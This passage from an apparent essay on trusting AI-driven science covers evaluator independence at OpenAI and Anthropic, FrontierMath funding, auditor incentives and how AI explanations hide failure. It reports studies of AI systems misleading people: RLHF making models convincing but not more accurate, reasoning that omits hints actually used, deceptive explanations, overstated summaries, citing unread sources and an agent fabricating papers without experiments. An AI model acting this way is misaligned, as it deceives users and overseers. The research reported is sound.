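OpenAI's records could bring us much closer to an answer. The account settings would show whether the drafts were eligible for training. OpenAI switched to a newer version of the model during the effort, and the list of training data for each version would show whether the drafts were used. Logs would show what the agents had looked up, and staff messages would show how much of the pair's method the rumour had revealed. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. These would show what staff told the agents, but not what the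 model had learned beforehand. La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* concludes that we still do not know for certain what happened.

The theorem is equally true whether the model found its own route to the solution or absorbed somebody else's, but a model that found its own deserves more confidence on the next problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also treats a practical question as central to the affair, namely whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

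### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

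The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. This third edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026.

Some of the fall may come from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

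Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses to evaluate its models. Without this disclosure, outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memory, which matters especially for science. The Index is also limited because it measures what companies say about their models, not whether the models are good, so a company could score 95 on it and still announce a false discovery.

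### Reasons for secrecy, and controlled access

Some secrecy is reasonable. A model that can design medicines may also design poisons, and that risk can justify withholding its weights or certain results, but it rarely justifies hiding how many of its predictions failed. Privacy is a good reason not to publish patients' records. It also prevents OpenAI from settling the credit dispute by publishing its training data, which may include other customers' conversations.

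Trade secrets are different because they protect only the company. A firm is entitled to keep its methods from competitors, but if it withholds what readers would need to check a claim, they should believe the claim less.

Controlled access lets qualified outsiders examine a company's confidential material under agreed rules. Medical researchers have long analysed patients' records this way, working on a secure computer and taking away only the statistics. For the Codex question, an inspector could search the training data for the pair's drafts and publish only what the search covered and whether it found them.

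The difficulty is in the terms on which a company lets outsiders in. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine the safety of its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the conditions for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

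These reporting rules are fairly good, but they do not settle how much Apollo gets to see. Within three weeks, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to part of the training of one model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that it covered the company's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

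The assessment concerns safety, but inspectors of scientific claims would face the same problem. When the evidence has to stay secret, the company can at least publish the terms of access, and the inspectors can list what they asked for and did not get.

### The case against transparency

Several philosophers doubt that disclosure improves trust. Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that transparency reduces secrecy, but that deception is what really damages trust. Releasing many documents does not mean that anyone understands them, and people who know that their words will become public may choose them less honestly. If a company publishes a million lines of code, most readers may learn nothing from it. O'Neill wants information that its audience can understand and assess.

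Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argues that even honest disclosure can mislead. His argument draws on the emails that hackers stole from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in 2009. Many people have an idealized picture of how scientists work, so when they read ordinary professional talk in the emails, some wrongly concluded that the science was fraudulent. Something similar could happen if a company disclosed that 9,900 of its AI system's 10,000 drug candidates had failed. Readers might dismiss the other 100, even if every one had since passed a sound independent test.

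This is a good reason to explain raw records when releasing them, but not to prevent inspection. Several inquiries cleared the climate scientists of dishonesty, which was possible because they could examine the evidence. Without inspection, nobody could have distinguished these scientists from dishonest ones who had kept their emails private.

C. Thi Nguyen (2022) argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that experts often have good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify every decision to the public, they can invent reasons the public will accept, which is deceptive, or make only decisions they can justify in public terms, which wastes their expertise. The chemists' judgement that many of GNoME's crystals were trivial takes years of training to make and is hard to defend to a layperson, whereas anyone can understand a count of new materials. A laboratory that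 had to justify itself to the public might well try to increase that count.

Nguyen thinks we need oversight because it exposes bias and corruption, even though it also does damage. The damage should be smaller when the inspectors are experts themselves, since a chemist can explain a judgement about crystals to another chemist without simplifying it. Most of AGMAI's list would allow this kind of inspection, because companies would provide records that mathematicians know how to read. A patient who never reads a provenance record still has a better reason to believe a finding if people who understand the record have examined it and were free to object.

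## Who counts as an independent evaluator?

The experts who examine a company's records on the public's behalf may themselves depend on the company. Independent evaluation is checking by people whose money, access, selection and right to publish do not depend on the party they are checking. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not in another, so it helps to ask about each separately:

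- Who pays the evaluator, in money or in kind?
- Who chose it, and who could replace it?
- Who decides what it sees?
- Who can edit, delay or block its report?
- Does it have the skill to find faults?

Skill is not a form of independence, but an evaluator who cannot recognize a fault will give a favourable report however free it is.

Suppose a company has an AI system that predicts which drug compounds will damage the liver, and a university group tests it. The group knows the subject well, is funded by a public grant and can publish whatever it finds. But the company supplies the 200 test compounds. The system misjudges 2% of familiar compounds, meaning those that resemble the ones it learned from, and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The company sends 190 familiar compounds and 10 unfamiliar ones. On average, the group will find about 7 errors and honestly report an error rate of about 3.4%. A drug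 maker with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar compounds would see an error rate of 16%.

A consultant paid by the company could have produced a more accurate figure if she had picked the compounds herself. Readers who judge a test only by who paid for it would have trusted the less accurate figure.

### A group that turned down a company board

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, does well on most of these questions, although it advises and does not check proofs. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces the group to OpenAI's response to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a critical statement endorsed by nearly 8,000 mathematicians. Some mathematicians turned down OpenAI's proposed board, with the company's agreement, and invited AGMAI's other members themselves. The group is unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides its legal, technical and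 communications support.

AGMAI publishes its recommendations and offers them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. Its members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from what Hairer calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements". AGMAI promises not to publish other mathematicians' comments without their approval, which protects people who criticize a powerful company. However, its founding statement does not explain what AGMAI will keep secret for the companies.

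The group is weakest on access. Its founding statement gives it no right to see a company's records, so it has to rely on companies to tell it about unreleased results. Hairer also expects companies to use its advice in their publicity, and admits that they can ignore it. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that advising companies was useful, since they could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they cared about academic standards. He may be right about AGMAI's influence, but mathematicians on OpenAI's payroll would have found it much harder to call publicly for the release of the Yang–Mills material while OpenAI's chosen committee was still holding it.

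### Who paid for FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with a previous best of 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known about the funding. The Decoder reports that, according to the post, more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their problems.

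Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see them and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. OpenAI therefore had most of the answers to a test of its own model, though this does not show that it used them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate. But The Decoder quotes Glazer as saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

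Epoch was always free to test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Fortune (2025) reports that Besiroglu apologized and blamed the contract. The contract explains only part of the failure, since Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

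Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also arranged for OpenAI to receive the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-back problems. Epoch now lists its larger donations, including $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. OpenAI kept ownership of the problems it had commissioned.

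The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had updated the problems, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. But anyone who had judged the product by OpenAI's December score would have expected far too much of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

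In the FrontierMath case, outsiders did not know about the evaluator's ties to the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, disclosed its ties to Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. METR was studying how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is a scientific question about a company's own product.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill. It does accept free use of companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used this access mostly for analysing data when it evaluated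 Anthropic. The free access probably matters less than the fact that Anthropic invited METR and decided what it could see.

METR's record suggests that a company may invite an evaluator willing to criticize it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic gave METR greater access after this review, which is better evidence of METR's independence than any statement by either organization.

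METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was an index that combines many test scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing it gave anything from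 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and individual productivity does not measure how fast a whole company moves.

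METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

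Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the decision more fully. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others a "roadmap", increasing the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but because both favour redaction, outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have redacted for safety alone.

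### What can a reader infer from a redacted verdict?

A reader who cannot see METR's evidence can still ask how likely METR would have been to reach the same verdict if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she initially thinks there is an even chance that progress has roughly doubled. If an evaluator would report a doubling in 80% of cases where it had happened and in 20% where it had not, the report should raise her confidence to 80%. If the evaluator were careless or beholden to the company, and would report a doubling in 60% of the cases where it had not happened instead of 20%, her confidence should rise only to 57%. Without the evidence, how much the report should change her mind depends on how reliable she thinks the evaluator is. If METR had published the evidence, she could also have learned from whether other specialists found mistakes in it.

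People often give extra weight to a finding that the company would have disliked. That rule is hard to apply here because Anthropic's preference is unclear. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down, and the company had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

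METR had also seen a private version of that August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can therefore learn something from even a redacted evaluation that was not in the company's own report.

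The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. The claim that progress sped up rests partly on test scores that METR could publish. Its explanation of the speed-up and its forecast are harder to check, because Anthropic was especially unwilling to reveal what was driving progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. A reader can reasonably be more confident that progress sped up than that AI caused 80% of it or that it will continue.

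In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this is unsatisfactory. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic did not meet this standard, although METR told readers where important evidence was missing. It had also done this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

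When the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator could examine it separately with different methods. This would help most if someone other than the company chose that evaluator.

### Terms of access and the freedom to talk

In October 2026, Anthropic began a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk staff. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but neither rule covers who chooses the evaluator.

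NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, which determines their right to publish. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the two higher levels don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is at the highest level. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is at the lowest, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights. A press release could call both independent evaluators, so readers need to know each one's level of access.

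Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compares them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners who inspect large banks. He expects METR to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. This is a reason to read METR's reports as findings about the parts it examined, not as approval of Anthropic as a whole.

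Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a case that may have made OpenAI employees more cautious. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI objected to how it was done.

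Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees elsewhere might become afraid to talk to evaluators, especially if they don't know what they are allowed to say. Less than a week later, METR proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff in private. Companies could also write down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, so that nobody loses a job for breaking a rule they didn't know about.

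### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Organizations usually choose and pay their own auditors. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose the next contract. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. A single scandal cannot show that the money caused the failure, but an experiment on pollution audits in India gives much stronger evidence that such payments can cause audits to fail.

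In Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a certified auditor each year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) randomly put about half of 473 plants under a different system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

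Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. The experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging a scientific claim, so an AI company's evaluator might have more room to be lenient without anyone noticing.

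A levy could apply the same principle to AI. Companies would pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund. The United States already does something like this for medicines. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since the 1990s, but they do not choose who reviews their drugs. They still have some influence, because the FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years.

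Government institutes are not paid by the companies they evaluate. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, is publicly funded and tests some models before their release. But it has relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, whereas the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the maker withholds data. Governments also have interests of their own, such as attracting investment from AI companies, and a new government can change an institute's priorities.

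Accreditation would allow only auditors who meet a professional standard to do the work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed part of what such a system would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance for safety and security claims. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A similar scale for scientific claims could let readers know how thoroughly each claim had been checked. However, accreditation does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient accredited auditor, and Gujarat's regulator had also certified its auditors.

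Academic replication is the most independent model in most respects. Nusrat and Nusrat, for example, chose which of Kosmos's hypotheses to test, and Edison Scientific could not stop them from publishing. But they could use only the data available to them, and scientists get little credit for repeating other people's work. The cost of the largest AI efforts is also an obstacle.

Paying academics to replicate a random sample of findings based on public data would probably do more good than a new system of auditors. Evaluators of secret data and models need a legal right to see them, and a levy is the best way to pay these evaluators. Until there is a levy, a company that wants outsiders to believe its evaluator could ask a scientific society to choose the evaluator, and publish the contract before the work begins.

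## How do persuasive explanations hide uncertainty and failure?

Few people will read an independent evaluator's report. Most are far more likely to read an explanation of the result, which an AI system may well have written. An explanation is evidence for the result only if it would have been harder to write if the result were false, but a good explanation can feel like evidence even when it isn't.

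Suppose an AI system tests 200 genes for a link with a disease, and none is linked. If unlinked genes pass the test 1% of the time, about two will pass. The system then writes a paragraph about each of those, describing how the gene might cause inflammation and citing real papers. It could have written a similar paragraph about most of the other 198. The paragraph therefore gives a reader no reason to become more confident that the gene is linked to the disease, and any confidence she gains from it is cultivated trust.

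### Training that rewards approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This makes the chatbot more accurate if people can recognize correct answers, but otherwise it may only make the chatbot better at looking accurate.

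In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model more convincing but no better at either task. After this training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems.

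Those models are long obsolete, and developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing programs that pass tests. But no computer can reliably grade an interpretation of a biology experiment, so approval is likely to matter more in training for that task.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which about 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers estimated the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce accuracy. The researchers deliberately selected for persuasion, which is more extreme than training an AI research assistant to please scientists. Still,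 the experiments are strong evidence that a model can become more convincing while becoming less accurate.

### Length and fluency

Readers who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge answers this way. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

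Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, would have been higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

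The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of the model's certainty. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The number of factual claims may have a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions that made models more persuasive generally also led them to make more claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims could account for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and that it also predicted which humans were more persuasive. An answer with 20 checkable claims takes much longer to check than to read.

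These studies tested members of the public, mostly on trivia, exam questions or politics. Researchers have more knowledge to draw on, but they may face a similar problem. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observed 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, as they thought aloud while using AI tools to search the literature and develop ideas. The tools' confident tone made it harder for them to tell which outputs most needed checking. The study was too small to estimate how many errors this causes.

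### Reasons written to fit the answer

An explanation may also have little to do with how a system reached its answer. Steyvers and colleagues had a model choose an answer, then explain it in a separate step. In their second experiment, they also told the model how sure to sound.

In one question, the model had to say what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. It correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The model hedged only because it was instructed to, but readers tend to take such a hedge as a sign of honesty.

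Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Current models may do better or worse. In science, a system could similarly favour a hypothesis because a famous laboratory proposed it, then present the hypothesis as following from the data.

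In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to reasons for a wrong answer. They had GPT-3 complete "This is false because" for true news headlines and "This is true because" for false ones. The 589 participants rated how true each statement seemed from 1 to 5, saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their rating.

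Wrong verdicts misled people more than the explanations added to them, but the explanations increased the effect. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.3. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by about 1.7 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.7.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result is less certain because the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. If people already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations may have had less room to change their ratings.

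Logically invalid explanations were less persuasive, but the study found no sign that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better protected. Current models write much better than GPT-3, and their mistakes are less likely to be obvious from the logic alone.

### Summaries that lose the limits

Shortening a sound explanation can make it misleading. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about particular people into statements about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

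One study reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The sentence being summarized gave the doses and the length of the trial but did not mention safety.

The summary also drops any indication of how many patients benefited. Linguists call such unquantified statements generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which leaves open whether this is true of all patients, most or only some. They warn that generics invite overgeneralization, especially when audiences interpret them differently.

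Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those by expert writers at *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The worst of the newer models, LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralized in up to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalization.

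Their criteria are strict, so these figures probably overstate the harm. In a finding about coffee and heartbeats, a model changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase". They counted this as a broader claim, but it would mislead few readers. The dulaglutide summary, however, could affect what a doctor prescribes.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer systems on long reports that draw on many documents. It uses "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole justifies, even though some of that evidence supports it. For each main claim, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence against it. An AI judge then scored the claim from 1 to 5, where a score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially overstated.

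Every system overstated at least 22% of its claims. Across four sets of questions, the figure was about a quarter for GPT Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and between 85% and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge that flagged overstated claims was probably somewhat too strict, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags, but the differences between systems are still large. The study also suggests that Claude's good results on single papers in 2025 are a poor guide to how newer versions combine many papers.

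Some overstated claims came from combining true findings. One report described three techniques that can each make an AI model cheaper to run, and concluded that using all three would keep even the largest models fast. None of the evidence came from testing them together. Overstatement was also worse when the question was which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because this implied that one of them was.

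The systems often had not read their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the documents it cited in one set of reports, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts, which are unlikely to include the limitations section. Relying on abstracts can cause a similar problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested only one model and found that it usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion.

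*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI tools changed the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar.

### Reports without the failures

A summary cannot restore what the original report left out. If a system tried six statistical tests and reported only the one that worked, even a faithful summary of that report will mislead. An explanation of why that test was used can make the omission harder to notice, because it gives a scientific reason for a choice the system may have made only after seeing the results.

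*BadScientist* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which an AI agent wrote papers without running any experiments. The agent made them convincing with tactics such as claiming large improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison and adding statistics that looked careful. AI reviewers often scored these papers high enough for acceptance, sometimes after warning that the results might not be genuine. Human reviewers might have done better, but they would have had the same polished text to work from.

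### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI can also mislead the scientists who use it. They describe three illusions of understanding, which are false beliefs about how well one understands something.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency of people to think they understand a phenomenon in more detail than they do. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, with no basis for this. Similarly, a scientist whose AI model predicts a disease with 97% accuracy may think she understands the disease, even though the model's predictions may have little to do with what causes it.

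Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they consider only those that suit their tools. When social scientists moved more studies online, they used more questionnaires and fewer measures of actual behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to put online. AI could narrow research in the same way, since it is better suited to questions that can be answered with large amounts of numerical data.

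Scientists under the illusion of objectivity think that an AI tool has no point of view or can represent every point of view. Messeri and Crockett's example is the proposal to replace human participants in social science with simulated ones. The simulated answers would reflect the training data and the developers' choices, but researchers might treat them as the views of people in general.

Messeri and Crockett support their argument with psychology and the history of science, but do not measure how often scientists using AI suffer from these illusions. They expect the problem to persist as AI improves. This is plausible for the illusion of explanatory depth, because people have less reason to question a system that is nearly always right. So scientists' own sense of understanding cannot justify applying Heidari and Mohseni's label for findings that people understand.

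### Checking confidence against outcomes

One remedy is to require systems to state their confidence as a number, then check how often their claims turn out to be right. A source is calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Suppose a system reports 100 findings, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. Later experiments confirm 45 of the first group, which is 75%, and 24 of the second, which is 60%. The system was overconfident by 15 percentage points on the first group and exactly right on the second. Its expected calibration error, a measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, is the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

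0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers decide which findings to doubt. If the system had given all 100 findings a confidence of 69%, its calibration error would have been zero, because 69 of them were right, but every finding would have looked equally doubtful.

Steyvers and colleagues provide some evidence that stating confidence helps. To simulate a model that always expressed its confidence accurately, they selected the cases in which an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to find better ones. Outside an experiment, a doubtful reader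 could ask an expert or wait for another study.

Stated confidence has to come from a record of outcomes for the same kind of claim. For example, experts found that only 58% of the Kosmos interpretations they checked were accurate, so labelling every statement with the overall rate of 79% would have badly overstated the accuracy of the interpretations. Building such a record is slow in science because it may take years to find out whether a claim is right.

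### Putting the contrary evidence back

Reporting failures alongside successes takes less work. If readers know that two of the 200 genes passed and that about two would pass by chance alone, they can see, without knowing any biology, that the explanations are worth little. For the same reason, AGMAI asks companies how many comparable problems their models failed to solve.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested a similar remedy for summaries. They gave two models the full text of the documents the models had cited and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna, and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone achieved nearly as much. This may partly explain why asking for accuracy backfired in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, although those models already had the text.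 A general request not to make mistakes also gives a model less guidance than an instruction about how strong its claims should be.

In another test, models revised their reports using the evidence the two search agents had collected for and against each claim. Sonnet 5's score against experts' marking criteria rose 12 points from 64.4, compared with 1.1 points when it revised without new material. Presumably the weaknesses were already in its sources, but it had not looked for them until it was given the evidence.

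### Explanations tested by use

A more demanding remedy is to test whether people can use an explanation. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it sees more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would have by studying the data on their own.

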